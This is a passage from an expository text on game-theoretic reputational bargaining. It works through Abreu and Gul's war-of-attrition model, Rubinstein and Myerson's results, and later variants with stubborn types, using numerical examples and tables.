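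λ_i = r_j(1 − α_i) / (α_1 + α_2 − 1).

The formulas for the exhaustion times and the initial concession are the same as before. Abreu and Gul's Proposition 1 establishes that this game has exactly one equilibrium, by the argument already given for the birds. A rational player i can always have 1 − α_j by conceding, and gains the prize on top of that if player j concedes at the start. The expected payoff is therefore

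(1 − α_j) + F_j(0) · (α_1 + α_2 − 1).

Suppose player 1 demands 0.6 and player 2 demands 0.7. Both have a discount rate of 0.1 per month, and each is uncompromising with probability 0.05.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Share from conceding | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Cost of waiting, per month | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Equivalent stake, v_i (months) | 10 | 7.5 |
| Concession rate, per month | 0.133 | 0.1 |
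| Exhaustion time (months) | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| Initial concession | 0 | 0.527 |
| Expected payoff of the rational type | 0.458 | 0.400 |

Player 2, who demands more, has the longer exhaustion time and so concedes at once with probability 0.527. If player 2 does not, the dispute lasts about four more months on average. A rational player 2 expects to get 0.4, no more than by accepting player 1's demand immediately.

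The two payoffs add up to 0.858, so the players lose about 0.14 of the pie. Almost all of this loss comes from delay, because the players never reach agreement only when both are uncompromising.

### Why a smaller demand makes a bargainer stronger

Player 1 has the shorter exhaustion time, and so wins the reputation race, when

(1 − α_1) / (r_1 · ln(1/z_1)) > (1 − α_2) / (r_2 · ln(1/z_2)).

As with the birds, we can read each side as one player's strength. This strength is proportional to 1 − α_i, the share that the player's demand leaves for the opponent.

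By holding out, player 2 loses interest on the share it could have today, which is 0.4 if player 1 demands 0.6 but only 0.2 if player 1 demands 0.8. Player 2 therefore loses more by waiting when the demand is smaller, and will hold out only if player 1 is conceding faster. Faster concession builds player 1's reputation faster. A smaller demand also reduces what each player gains when the other concedes, but this raises both concession rates in the same proportion and does not affect whose reputation reaches certainty first.

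The next table varies player 1's demand and leaves everything else in the example alone.

| Player 1's demand | Initial concession | Expected payoff, player 1 | Expected payoff, player 2 | Share of the pie lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Player 1, 0.632 | 0.300 | 0.516 | 0.184 |
| 0.7 | Neither | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | Player 2, 0.527 | 0.458 | 0.400 | 0.142 |
| 0.5 | Player 2, 0.698 | 0.440 | 0.500 | 0.060 |
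| 0.4 | Player 2, 0.776 | 0.378 | 0.600 | 0.022 |

A stronger player does not always get a higher payoff. With a demand of 0.4, player 1 wins immediately more than three quarters of the time but wins very little. Player 1's payoff is highest at a demand just below 0.6. This matters when bargainers can choose their demands, but here the demands are given.

The loss is greatest when the players are equally strong. Abreu and Gul point out that two identical players who each demand α lose at least 2α − 1 of the pie, which is 0.4 when both demand 0.7.

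Impatience weakens a bargainer. If player 1's discount rate doubled to 0.2 in the original example, player 2 would have to concede twice as fast to keep player 1 willing to wait, so player 2's reputation would grow twice as fast. Player 1 would then make the initial concession, with probability 0.63.

### Free offers between players who are certainly rational

Real bargainers can make new offers as well as wait or give in. Player 2 could offer to take 0.65 instead of 0.7, or propose splitting the difference. If both players are certain to be rational, the ability to make such offers eliminates the war of attrition, as in Rubinstein's model.

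In that model of alternating offers, suppose that when player i rejects an offer, Δ_i months pass before the opponent can respond to player i's counter-offer. Let x_i be the share that player i asks for when proposing. Player 1 will leave player 2 just enough to make rejection pointless, which is the present value of what player 2 could get by counter-offering. The same holds with the roles reversed, so

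1 − x_1 = x_2 · e^(−r_2 Δ_2)

1 − x_2 = x_1 · e^(−r_1 Δ_1).

These equations have one solution, which gives the share that the first proposer asks for and the other side accepts immediately. With equal patience and equal delays, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ), where δ is the present value of a pie received one round later. If δ is 0.99, the proposer gets about 0.5025. In *Binding Agreements I*, Ray (2006) presents the model as a beautiful example of the power of subgame perfection, although subgame perfection did not narrow the outcomes of the basic war of attrition.

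When the delays are short, player 1's share is close to

r_2 Δ_2 / (r_1 Δ_1 + r_2 Δ_2).

The split therefore depends on the ratio of the two delays, as in the earlier example of counter-offers that take 5 and 10 seconds. It also depends on the order of offers. Pei asks what happens if player 1 makes two offers in a row and then player 2 makes one. Solving this version in the same way gives player 1 about two thirds of the pie if the players are equally patient and rounds are short. If player 2 instead made three offers after player 1's two, player 1 would get about two fifths.

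Fanning and Wolitzky report that critics object to this dependence because an outside observer rarely knows such details. Motty Perry and Philip Reny tried to avoid a fixed procedure by letting players make offers at any time, as long as each waited a minimum time between their own offers. Abreu and Gul note that the division in that model still depends on the ratio of the two minimum times.

### When only one player may be fixed on a demand

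Now suppose that player 1 demands a share of 0.6 and is uncompromising with probability 0.05, while player 2 is known to be rational. Either can propose any split. Myerson showed that if offers are frequent, player 2 accepts player 1's demand almost immediately. A player in this position also gives in at once in the war of attrition, where the only alternative is to wait. Being able to make counter-offers does not get player 2 a better outcome.

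Fanning and Wolitzky set out the reasoning in two steps, which we can follow with the discount rates of 0.1 per month. The first step is to show that player 2 cannot hold out for ever. Accepting now gives player 2 a share of 0.4. Suppose player 2 plans to refuse for the next 24 months. If player 1 drops the demand during that time, player 2 gets at most the whole pie. If player 1 does not, anything player 2 gets afterwards is worth at most e^(−2.4), or about 0.09, today. Refusing can be worthwhile only if

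(1 − p) + 0.09p ≥ 0.4,

where p is the probability that player 1 keeps insisting. This means that p is at most 0.66. For player 2 to hold out through eight such periods, the probability that player 1 insists throughout could be at most 0.66^8, or 0.036. But it must be at least 0.05, because an uncompromising player 1 always insists. Player 2 must therefore give in within 16 years.

That limit is very weak, but the second step needs only some last date, T, by which player 2 gives in. Consider a short stretch of ε months before T. A rational player 1 can get 0.6 by insisting until T, and so will not settle for noticeably less. If player 1 drops the demand in the first nine tenths of the stretch, player 2 gains at most 0.06ε over the 0.4 available at its start. Otherwise, player 2 has waited for an even smaller improvement and ends up at least 0.03ε worse off. Refusing therefore makes sense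 for player 2 only if player 1 drops the demand in those nine tenths with probability at least one third.

The same calculation applies to the first nine tenths of the remaining time, and then to nine tenths of what is left. After eight repetitions, the probability that player 1 is still insisting is at most (2/3)^8, or 0.039, which is again below 0.05. So player 2 would not have refused at the beginning of the stretch, and T cannot be the last date unless it comes almost at the start of the bargaining.

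With each repetition, the players must be able to make offers within a shorter time. If offers come at fixed intervals, some delay may remain, but it goes to zero as the intervals do. This result holds however patient the players are and for any z_1 above zero, but a smaller z_1 requires more repetitions. If z_1 were one in a million, the argument would need 35 repetitions instead of eight, so offers would have to be much more frequent for it to work.

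Myerson's result closely resembles an older one about prices, the Coase conjecture. *Lecture 12* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains the conjecture with Coase's example of a government that is the only seller of a kind of land. After selling to the keenest buyers at a high price, the government would be tempted to cut the price for the rest. Buyers who foresee this will wait, so the seller has to compete with its own future offers. If it can change the price very often, its first price has to be near the lowest value that any buyer might place on the land. In Myerson's version, the player who may be uncompromising takes the place of a buyer who may have that lowest value.

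### Why free bargaining turns into a war of attrition

In the example where either player may be uncompromising, with demands of 0.6 and 0.7, if a rational player 2 offers to take 0.65, player 1 learns that player 2 is rational, because an uncompromising player 2 would never make that offer. Player 2 still does not know whether player 1 is rational. By Myerson's argument, player 2 will soon accept 0.4, the same share it would get by conceding outright.

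If player 2 offers a compromise, a rational player 1 can get 0.6 almost immediately by continuing to insist, and so would not make a counter-offer that they expected to bring less. Kodritsch (2012), in *Theory Reading Group*, calls this the "Coasian effect". A small concession loses a player as much as a complete one, so each rational player still has only two options, to imitate the uncompromising type or to concede.

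The birds' contest would be a war of attrition even without uncompromising types, which only select one of its equilibria. In bargaining, uncompromising types also create the war of attrition. If both players were known to be rational and could make any offer, they would agree at once, as in Rubinstein's model. Abreu and Gul contrast their approach with earlier bargaining models, including Ponsati and Sakovics's, that assume players can only wait or concede.

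The form of the uncertainty also matters. Suppose instead that each player has a private value for the item they are bargaining over. Offers then reveal something about those values, but the theory does not determine what to infer from an unexpected offer. If the opponent would take it as a sign of weakness, players will avoid making it. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that the threat of such inferences can support a vast range of equilibria. Abreu and Gul's model avoids this problem because only a rational player could make an unexpected offer.

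The conclusion that compromise is worthless fits poorly with many real negotiations. According to Wolitzky, studies of union contracts find more compromise settlements than war-of-attrition models predict, and one side rarely gives in completely. Records of eBay offers also show many bargainers splitting the difference. Either their opponents are less rigid than the model assumes, or revealing some flexibility hurts a bargainer less than Myerson's argument implies.

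### The same outcome under any procedure with frequent offers

Abreu and Gul's Proposition 4 makes the link to the war of attrition precise. It covers any bargaining procedure in which both players can make at least one offer within any short interval. They may alternate, make offers simultaneously or follow an irregular schedule, and one may make a hundred offers for each one the other makes. As the interval shrinks to zero, the probabilities of each division and date of agreement approach those in the concession game's unique equilibrium.

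In the example, player 2 therefore concedes near the start with a probability close to 0.527, whether the players alternate or player 1 makes two offers in a row. In Rubinstein's model, the second procedure would raise player 1's share from about one half to about two thirds. Extra offers do not help player 1 in the example because a rational player who is not conceding only repeats the same demand.

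The outcome can depend on the players' patience even though it does not depend on the bargaining procedure. Discount rates have no effect on the division when only one player may be uncompromising. If both may be, discount rates determine how quickly each must concede, and so help determine which player has the stronger position.

The result also depends on the order in which the time between offers and the probabilities of inflexibility, z_1 and z_2, go to zero. Proposition 4 keeps z_1 and z_2 fixed while the time between offers goes to zero. If the time between offers were fixed and both probabilities were zero, the result would be Rubinstein's division, which depends on the timing of offers. The proposition is therefore most convincing when offers can follow each other quickly and the chance of meeting an inflexible opponent is not negligible.

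### A type that accepts less than it demands

The result also depends on uncompromising players never accepting less than they demand. Abreu and Gul give a counterexample, which they credit to a referee. It replaces the uncompromising player 1 with a type that always demands α_1 but will accept 80 per cent of it, so a type that demands 0.6 would accept 0.48.

Suppose that Rubinstein's model would give player 1 half the pie under the procedure in use. A rational player 2 who wants to end the dispute can now offer 0.48 instead of 0.6. The irrational player 1 accepts, but a rational player 1 refuses, because refusing shows that player 1 is rational too. Both players then know that the other is rational, and player 1 gets 0.5 under Rubinstein's division.

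Refusing an offer of 0.48 now reveals that player 1 is rational, whereas in the original model both types could refuse it. A rational player 1's share after refusing depends on the timing of offers. If player 1 could make counter-offers a little faster, so that Rubinstein's division gave them 0.55, they would get 0.55. Timing affects player 1's share in this way whenever Rubinstein's division would give them between 0.48 and 0.6.

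This type is plausible, since many people open with a demand that they are prepared to reduce. Abreu and Gul thought that the outcome might again be independent of the bargaining procedure if there were many different irrational types, including some completely rigid ones that rational players could imitate, but they did not prove it.

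## Bargainers who choose which demand to hold to

If player 2 insists on 0.7, player 1 does best with a demand just below 0.6, but player 1 cannot choose a demand in the one-demand model. That model also limits the possible agreements to the two fixed demands, while Abreu and Gul consider it essential that a theory of bargaining allow many different agreements. In their full model, each side has several uncompromising types, each fixed on a different demand, and a rational bargainer chooses which type to imitate.

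### Announcing a demand

Player i is still uncompromising with probability z_i. A share π_i(α) of the uncompromising versions of player i insist on the demand α, and both players know these shares. The game then runs as follows:

1. Player 1 announces a demand, α_1.
2. Player 2 either accepts, taking 1 − α_1, or announces a demand α_2 that clashes with α_1, so that the two add up to more than 1. An uncompromising player 2 accepts only if α_1 leaves at least as much as that type insists on.
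3. If the demands clash, player 1 can concede at once. Otherwise the war of attrition begins, with the same concession rates as before.

A rational player has no reason to announce a demand that no uncompromising type makes. Doing so would reveal that the player is rational, which by Myerson's argument is as bad as conceding.

Let μ_i(α) be the probability that a rational player i announces α. After the announcement, player i's reputation is

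z_i π_i(α) / (z_i π_i(α) + (1 − z_i) μ_i(α)).

For example, suppose the 1,000 possible versions of player 2 consist of 25 fixed on 0.5, 25 fixed on 0.7 and 950 rational ones. If 200 of the rational versions announce 0.7, a player 2 who announces 0.7 has a reputation of 25/225, or 0.11. If only 50 do, the reputation is 25/75, or 0.33. The starting reputations in the war of attrition therefore depend on how rational players behave, whereas in the one-demand model they were z_1 and z_2.

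### Why imitation settles at one point

A rational player 2 prefers a demand that few other rational player 2s make, because player 1 is then more likely to believe that player 2 is uncompromising. Suppose player 1 always demands 0.6 and is uncompromising with probability 0.05, both discount rates are 0.1 per month, and player 2 is as in the last example. The next table shows what a rational player 2 would expect to get from each demand.

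| Share of rational players 2 who demand 0.7 (the rest demand 0.5) | Reputation after demanding 0.7 | Expected payoff from 0.7 | Reputation after demanding 0.5 | Expected payoff from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.026 | 0.406 |
| 0.10 | 0.208 | 0.579 | 0.028 | 0.414 |
| 0.21 | 0.112 | 0.422 | 0.032 | 0.422 |
| 0.30 | 0.081 | 0.400 | 0.036 | 0.429 |

In the first row, only uncompromising types demand 0.7, so every rational player 1 gives in to it immediately. Rational players 2 would therefore switch to 0.7, which would make the demand less convincing and lower its payoff. In the last row, too many demand 0.7, and they would do better with 0.5. The two payoffs are equal only when about 21 per cent demand 0.7, and both are then above the 0.4 that player 2 would get by accepting.

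This effect, which Fanning and Wolitzky call "strategic substitutability", is the second source of uniqueness in the model. Suppose there were two equilibria, and rational players demanded 0.7 more often in the second. The payoff from 0.7 would then be lower in the second equilibrium than in the first, and the payoff from 0.5 would be higher. Since the two payoffs were equal in the first equilibrium, they could not also be equal in the second.

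Both players' rational types must still finish conceding at the same time, which is the first source of uniqueness. Each pair of announced demands therefore has a single continuation, with definite payoffs that the players can compare when choosing what to demand.

Uncompromising types of player 2 are evenly divided between the two demands in this example, but almost four fifths of rational types choose the smaller one. A smaller demand makes a bargainer stronger in the war of attrition, so the bargainer can succeed with a reputation of 0.03 instead of 0.11.

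If a rational player 2 imitates one demand, they also imitate every higher one. If they never made some higher demand, making it would convince the opponent that they were uncompromising, and so would get them more than the lower demand. Levin (2006), in notes on the model, gives the same rule for both players. Sanktjohanser (2022), in *Optimally Stubborn*, illustrates it with two equally patient players who announce their demands simultaneously. The possible demands are 1/3, 2/5, 3/5, 2/3 and 19/20, and each player is uncompromising with probability 1/3. Rational players imitate every demand except 1/3. Among the other four, demands in the middle of the range are the weakest evidence of an uncompromising type, because they appeal most to rational players, who make them often.

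### What is unique and what is not

Abreu and Gul's Proposition 2 states that every game of this kind has a sequential equilibrium and that all its sequential equilibria give the same probability distribution over outcomes, where an outcome is a division of the pie and a date of agreement. A sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each plan is also optimal after unexpected moves, given consistent beliefs. The proposition assumes that player 1's greediest possible demand is incompatible with every possible demand of player 2. Sanktjohanser notes that without an assumption of this kind, equilibria can also exist in which rational players make demands that distinguish them from uncompromising players.

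Under the proposition, player 1's choice of demand need not be unique. If player 1's reputation is low enough after each of several demands, a rational player 2 answers each with player 2's own greediest demand. Player 1 may then be indifferent among those demands, and more than one set of imitation probabilities can be an equilibrium.

These equilibria differ only in what player 1 announces before giving in. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible versions of player 1 are fixed on 0.5, and that player 1's reputation must be 1/4 at the start of a fight over that demand. Exactly 30 rational versions must hold out past the first instant. If 300 rational versions announce 0.5, 270 of them concede immediately, and if 500 announce it, 470 do. The versions that concede immediately get the same share whatever they announced, so the distribution of outcomes does not change.

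The order of announcements, however, can change the outcome. For example, if both players are uncompromising and each insists on only 0.4, whoever announces second accepts the other's demand and gets 0.6. Abreu and Gul extend their result about bargaining procedures to several demands only if the same player always announces first. They do not regard this as a flaw, because they think who announces a demand first is a real feature of a negotiation, unlike whether someone needs five or ten seconds to make a counter-offer.

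*Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where one bargainer can also take the dispute to a third party. The distribution of outcomes is unique for each order of announcements but may differ between the two orders. Sanktjohanser reports that if the players announce simultaneously, the outcome is unique only among symmetric equilibria, in which both players follow the same plan.

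### The share that each player can secure

The outcome becomes simpler as uncompromising types become rare. Suppose that z_1 and z_2 go to zero at the same rate, while the shares π_i(α) stay fixed. If rational players keep making a particular demand with some probability that does not vanish, the reputation that goes with it shrinks in proportion to z_i. As in the one-demand game, the player with the lower concession rate then surrenders almost immediately. Player 2 is that player when

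r_1(1 − α_2) < r_2(1 − α_1).

Suppose player 1 demands α_1, which is at most r_2/(r_1 + r_2). The right-hand side is then at least r_1 r_2/(r_1 + r_2). Any clashing demand α_2 exceeds 1 − α_1, so 1 − α_2 is less than α_1. The left-hand side is therefore less than r_1 r_2/(r_1 + r_2), and player 2 surrenders whichever clashing demand they choose.

In the limit, player 1 can therefore secure the largest available demand that does not exceed r_2/(r_1 + r_2), and by the same argument player 2 can secure the largest that does not exceed r_1/(r_1 + r_2). Abreu and Gul prove this as Proposition 5. Each player's share has the *other* player's discount rate in the numerator, so the more patient player gets more. Levin's notes have the player's own rate there, which would give the less patient player more.

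The two ideal shares add up to 1, so if each player has an available demand close to their own ideal share, their guaranteed payoffs add up to nearly 1 and little of the pie can be lost through delay. If every number between 0 and 1 is within ε of some available demand for each player, the loss is at most 4ε once uncompromising types are rare enough.

These are also the shares in Rubinstein's model when offers are frequent and both players take equally long to respond. But here they do not depend on how often each side makes offers, as long as the time between offers goes to zero before the probabilities of uncompromising types do.

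### An example with five possible demands

Let r_1 = 0.05 and r_2 = 0.10 per month, and let each player's possible demands be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The ideal shares are 0.10/0.15, or 2/3, for player 1 and 1/3 for player 2. The largest available demands below these are 0.6 and 0.3, so together the players can secure at least 0.9 of the pie.

If player 1 demands 0.6, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04. Player 2's demands that clash with 0.6 are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which make the left-hand side 0.025, 0.020 and 0.015. Player 2 would surrender in each case, and so may as well accept 0.4 at the start.

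Player 2 accepts most of the time even when uncompromising types are not very rare. Suppose that all five demands are equally common among uncompromising types and that z_1 = z_2 = z. Suppose also that every rational player 1 announces 0.6, which makes that demand the weakest possible evidence that player 1 is uncompromising. Even then, a rational player 2 accepts immediately with probability 0.69 when z is 0.05, 0.94 when z is 0.001 and 0.996 when z is one in a million.

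The guarantees leave a tenth of the pie unassigned. What happens to that tenth depends on whether player 1 can do better by demanding 0.7. Player 2's best reply to 0.7 is 0.4, which makes the two sides of the inequality equal, since 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.10 × 0.3. A very small change in player 1's discount rate breaks the tie. The table shows the limiting payoffs if the type of player 1 that demands 0.7 is as common as the type of player 2 that demands 0.4.

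| Player 1's discount rate | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.050 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.051 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

At 0.049, player 1 can demand 0.7 and player 2 must give in. At 0.051, player 2 would win a war of attrition between demands of 0.7 and 0.4, so player 1 gets only 0.6. At exactly 0.050, player 1 demands 0.7, player 2 demands 0.4, and neither concedes at the start. They lose the disputed 0.1 to delay, and each gets only the guaranteed payoff.

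Strictly, these sets of demands do not meet the condition of Proposition 2, because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to exactly 1. Adding a type of player 1 that demands slightly more than 0.7 would satisfy the condition without changing the payoffs in the table.

If bargainers could choose demands at every hundredth instead of every tenth, the guarantees would be 0.66 and 0.33, so at most a hundredth of the pie could be lost.

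### Delay when no moderate demand is available

Delay usually disappears in the limit even when each player has only a few demands to choose from. Abreu and Gul's Proposition 6 covers any finite sets in which no pair of demands produces a tie, meaning that r_1/(1 − α_1) never equals r_2/(1 − α_2). The players then agree almost immediately on a division determined by the available demands and the discount rates, and the order of announcements makes no difference. The first and last rows of the table are examples.

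Equally patient players with the same possible demands always violate this condition. In Sanktjohanser's example, two such players can demand 2/5, 3/5 or 4/5, and each gets only 2/5 in the limit, so a fifth of the pie is lost. The delay that Compte and Jehiel found arises in the same way, because rational players in their symmetric model imitate only the lowest demand above one half.

If one of Sanktjohanser's two players were slightly more patient, that player would get 3/5 in the limit and the other 2/5, and nothing would be lost. But with discount rates such as 0.09 and 0.10, convergence to this limit is about as slow as it was for stakes of 9 and 10. Wolitzky tells his students to expect substantial delay when the sets of demands are not rich, and suggests that this makes the model useful for studying real disputes. For bargainers with similar patience, his advice is a better guide than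 Proposition 6 unless uncompromising types are extraordinarily rare.

### Extreme patience and extreme reputations

Moderate demands are attractive because a greedy bargainer risks losing the reputation race. A bargainer with an overwhelming advantage can ignore this risk. Abreu and Gul's Proposition 3 covers two such advantages and does not assume that uncompromising types are rare.

Suppose first that player 1 becomes far more patient than player 2, so that r_1/r_2 goes to zero while everything else stays fixed. Player 1's reputation then grows far faster than player 2's, and a rational player 2 gives in almost at once, whatever player 1 demands. Player 1 may therefore as well make the largest demand available. In the limit, a rational player 1 gets at least (1 − z_2) times that demand. If the largest demand is 0.7 and z_2 = 0.05, this is 0.665, and a rational player 2 gets at most 0.335.

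The second advantage is reputation. If z_1 goes to 1 while everything else stays fixed, a rational player 1 again gets at least (1 − z_2) times the greediest demand. If z_1 goes to zero instead, a rational player 2's payoff approaches their own greediest demand. This extends Myerson's result about a single player who may be uncompromising. When that player can choose between several demands, they choose the greediest.

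The contrast with the five-demand example arises because different probabilities go to zero. If only z_1 goes to zero, player 2 gets 0.7 despite being twice as impatient as player 1. If z_1 and z_2 go to zero at the same rate, player 2 is guaranteed only 0.3.

### Which conclusions depend on the distribution of demands

Several of the model's conclusions do not depend on what fraction of uncompromising bargainers insist on 0.5 and what fraction on 0.7, which would be hard to know. The distribution of outcomes is unique whatever the shares π_i(α) are. The bounds for extreme patience and extreme reputations depend only on the greediest demand and the probability that a player is uncompromising. The guarantees in the vanishing limit depend only on the available demands and the discount rates.

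*Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (2022) summarises *Bargaining and Reputation* as showing that bargainers get the Rubinstein shares if some uncompromising types demand exactly those shares. The later paper adds that the result still holds if some types demand the whole pie, which Abreu and Gul had excluded. Fanning and Wolitzky point out that the result also requires that none of the relevant demands become infinitely rarer than the others as uncompromising types become rarer. Otherwise the reputations that go with different demands would shrink at different speeds, and those speeds could determine who surrenders.

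Away from the limit, the distribution of uncompromising players' demands matters a lot. In the example where player 1 always demands 0.6, suppose that an uncompromising player 2 insists on 0.7 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. A rational player 2 now demands 0.7 with probability 0.40 and 0.5 with probability 0.22, and otherwise accepts immediately. Player 2's expected payoff falls from 0.422 to 0.400, which is what player 2 gets by accepting immediately, even though z_2 has not changed. Sanktjohanser notes that in the symmetric model, a suitable distribution can produce any payoff up to one half.

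The distribution can matter even in the limit if there is a tie. In the middle row of the discount-rate table, player 2 gets 0.3 when the two competing types are equally common. If player 2's type that demands 0.4 were twice as common as player 1's type that demands 0.7, player 1 would concede at the start half the time, and player 2 would get 0.35.

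## Other kinds of uncompromising bargainer

Abreu and Gul's uncompromising bargainers have fixed demands and make no choices. Later models change what these bargainers know and do, and several of these models have a different unique outcome or none.

### Getting stuck on a demand

In Kambe's *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (1999), every bargainer starts out rational, and the players simultaneously demand any share they choose. If the demands clash, then with probability z_i player i becomes committed to their demand and can neither lower it nor accept less. The opponent can't see whether this has happened. The players then fight the usual war of attrition.

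They settle on two demands that add up to 1 and would tie the race between reputations. The race is tied when

(1 − α_1) / (r_1 · ln(1/z_1)) = (1 − α_2) / (r_2 · ln(1/z_2)).

If the demands add up to 1, then 1 − α_1 is α_2 and 1 − α_2 is α_1. Substituting these and rearranging gives

α_i = r_j · ln(z_j) / (r_i · ln(z_i) + r_j · ln(z_j)).

(The 2020 draft of Fanning and Wolitzky's survey has ln(z_i) in the numerator, which does not solve the two equations it comes from.)

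Suppose the players are equally patient, with z_1 = 0.1 and z_2 = 0.01. Player 1 then demands 2/3, player 2 demands 1/3, and they agree immediately. If player 1 demanded 0.75 instead, player 1 would lose the race. Player 1 would then expect only the 2/3 available from conceding if not stuck with the demand, and less if stuck. Demanding less than 2/3 would also lower player 1's payoff.

An equal split would be unstable because player 1 could gain by demanding more. If player 2 demanded 0.5, player 1 could demand 0.6 and still have the stronger position. Player 2 would then concede immediately with probability 0.82, and player 1's expected payoff would be about 0.58.

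Fanning and Wolitzky describe the tied demands as the unique equilibrium in which nobody randomises over demands. This is very nearly right, but demands of 0.66 and 0.34 are also an equilibrium if players account for the chance that both get stuck. By asking for slightly more, player 1 would gain at most about 0.0003 from player 2's concessions but lose about 0.0006 from the one-in-a-thousand risk of permanent deadlock. In the abstract of his paper, Kambe makes the weaker claim that the set of equilibria is small when the probability of being stubborn is small.

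Agreement is immediate in this model even if stubbornness is common. Two equally patient players who each get stuck half the time still split the pie equally. As z_1 and z_2 go to zero at the same rate, the shares approach the standard limit shares, but only slowly. If player 1 is ten times as likely as player 2 to get stuck, player 1's share is still 0.57 when the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.0001.

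Pei says an advantage of the model is that it does not need a rich set of types, but asks why players would not know whether they are committed when they choose their demands. Sanktjohanser gives the example of a trade union that may not know how long its members will keep striking, and may not find out whether it can back down until it tries.

### Stubborn players who choose their demand

Other bargainers know in advance that they will be unable to back down. Sanktjohanser's example is Theresa May, who as British prime minister announced "red lines" for leaving the European Union. May chose the lines herself, and probably knew better than her counterparts how much retreating from them would hurt her politically at home.

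In Sanktjohanser's model, each player is stubborn with probability z and knows from the start whether they are stubborn. Stubborn players choose their demands strategically, as rational players do, but can never concede afterwards. The two players are equally patient and announce their demands simultaneously.

Any division of the pie can now be an equilibrium. Suppose that player 1 always demands 0.9 and player 2 always demands 0.1, whether or not they are stubborn, so they agree immediately. If player 2 unexpectedly demanded 0.5, Bayes' rule would not determine player 1's belief, so player 1 could conclude that player 2 is rational. By Myerson's argument, a rational player 2 would then give in at once and get 0.1, while a stubborn one would get nothing. Neither type of player 2 gains by asking for more, so this division is an equilibrium for any z.

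This threat works here because stubborn players choose their demands and, in equilibrium, have a reason not to choose 0.5. It does not work in Abreu and Gul's model if some type of player 2 always demands 0.5, because player 1 must then allow for the chance that a player 2 who demands 0.5 will never concede. It also does not work in Kambe's model, where a player 2 who demanded 0.5 might have become committed to that demand.

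Sanktjohanser focuses on symmetric equilibria, which differ in how much of the pie the players lose through delay. They lose nothing if everyone demands half, and they never agree if everyone demands the whole pie.

There are also equilibria in which the demand reveals the type. With z = 1/2, stubborn players can demand 1/3 and rational players 4/5:

- Two stubborn players agree at once, with an average share of 1/2 each.
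- A rational player who meets a stubborn one concedes immediately. The rational player gets 2/3 and the stubborn player 1/3.
- Two rational players fight a war of attrition in which each expects 1/5.

Rational players expect 0.433 on average and stubborn players 0.417. Stubborn players demand less because they cannot escape a deadlock. Only rational players fight, so delay now indicates that a player is rational.

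As stubborn players become rare, equilibria of this kind can be very wasteful. Stubborn players might demand 0.1 and rational players just over 0.9. Nearly every contest is then between two rational players who expect about 0.1 each, so together they lose about four fifths of the pie to delay. This prediction is hard to accept, because after the first announcement both players know that the other is rational, and they could agree to split the pie equally. Sanktjohanser acknowledges that if players could revise their demands, another equilibrium without this delay would exist.

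The waste also occurs in a second kind of equilibrium, where rational and stubborn players both randomise between the same two demands, so it does not depend on demands revealing types. With z = 0.1 and demands of 1/3 and 4/5, rational players choose the lower demand with probability 0.38 and stubborn players with probability 0.23. When the demands differ, the player asking for 4/5 concedes immediately with probability 0.72. Expected payoffs are 0.371 for rational players and 0.362 for stubborn players.

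Both types can be indifferent between the same two demands because a player loses little by being stubborn when demands are high. High demands slow concessions, so the date at which a rational player would give up, but a stubborn one cannot, is far in the future. A stubborn player who makes the higher demand is more likely to reach deadlock, but the loss from it is heavily discounted.

As z goes to zero, the expected payoff of both types approaches

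1/2 − (1/2 − α_1)² / (α_2 − 1/2),

where α_1 is now the lower demand and α_2 the higher one. The table shows how much this varies with the two demands.

| Lower demand | Higher demand | Rational players who choose the lower demand | Each player's payoff | Lost through delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.33 | 0.80 | 44% | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 11% | 0.14 | 0.71 |
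| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Any payoff between 0 and 1/2 is possible. Making uncompromising types rarer allows almost any amount of delay here, whereas it usually removes delay in Abreu and Gul's model.

Both types can randomise between demands of 1/3 and 4/5 only if z, the probability that a player is stubborn, is at most 0.627. Above that, a stubborn player would rather ask for 1/5, which is compatible with both demands, than risk meeting another stubborn player. As z approaches 1, the outcome of any symmetric equilibrium is either almost certainly an equal split or almost certainly deadlock.

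These results depend on letting players be certain that an unexpected demand came from a rational opponent. Sanktjohanser finds that if players must always allow some chance that the opponent is stubborn, the only symmetric equilibrium in which both types make the same demands is an equal split. That restriction is reasonable when nobody knows for sure that they could back down, as with the union, because an opponent has no basis for inferring from the union's demand something the union itself does not know.

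Adding a type that always demands exactly half also removes the multiplicity as all the stubborn and fixed types become rare. In that limit, rational players who pool with stubborn ones again demand half and get it. But if the only fixed type demands more than half, a range of payoffs remains even in the limit. The unique prediction therefore depends on a stubborn player who makes a moderate demand regardless of what others infer from it.

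### Plans that change over time

An uncompromising bargainer might also demand more each month, or demand less after a better offer. Abreu and Gul's types do neither. Abreu and Pearce allow any finite set of such plans, including plans that respond to the opponent's offers and actions. They also let the players affect each other's payoffs before they agree.

Two countries negotiating a treaty on pollution are in this position, since each chooses its own emissions until they sign. We can give them the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma in Wolitzky (2011), *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*. If both cut emissions, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get 0. A binding treaty can divide a total of 2 between them.

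Abreu and Pearce's prediction uses John Nash's theory of bargaining with threats. Given disagreement payoffs d_1 and d_2, Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises (u_1 − d_1)(u_2 − d_2), where u_1 and u_2 are the payoffs from the agreement. In this example, it splits the gain from agreeing equally. In the version with threats, each side first chooses what it will do until they agree, and those actions determine d_1 and d_2.

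If both countries pollute while they negotiate, the disagreement payoffs are zero and the treaty gives each of them 1. If country 1 cut its emissions while country 2 did not, the disagreement payoffs would be −1 and 3. These payoffs already add up to 2, the same total as under the treaty, so there would be no gain to split and country 1 would get −1. Each country therefore threatens to pollute.

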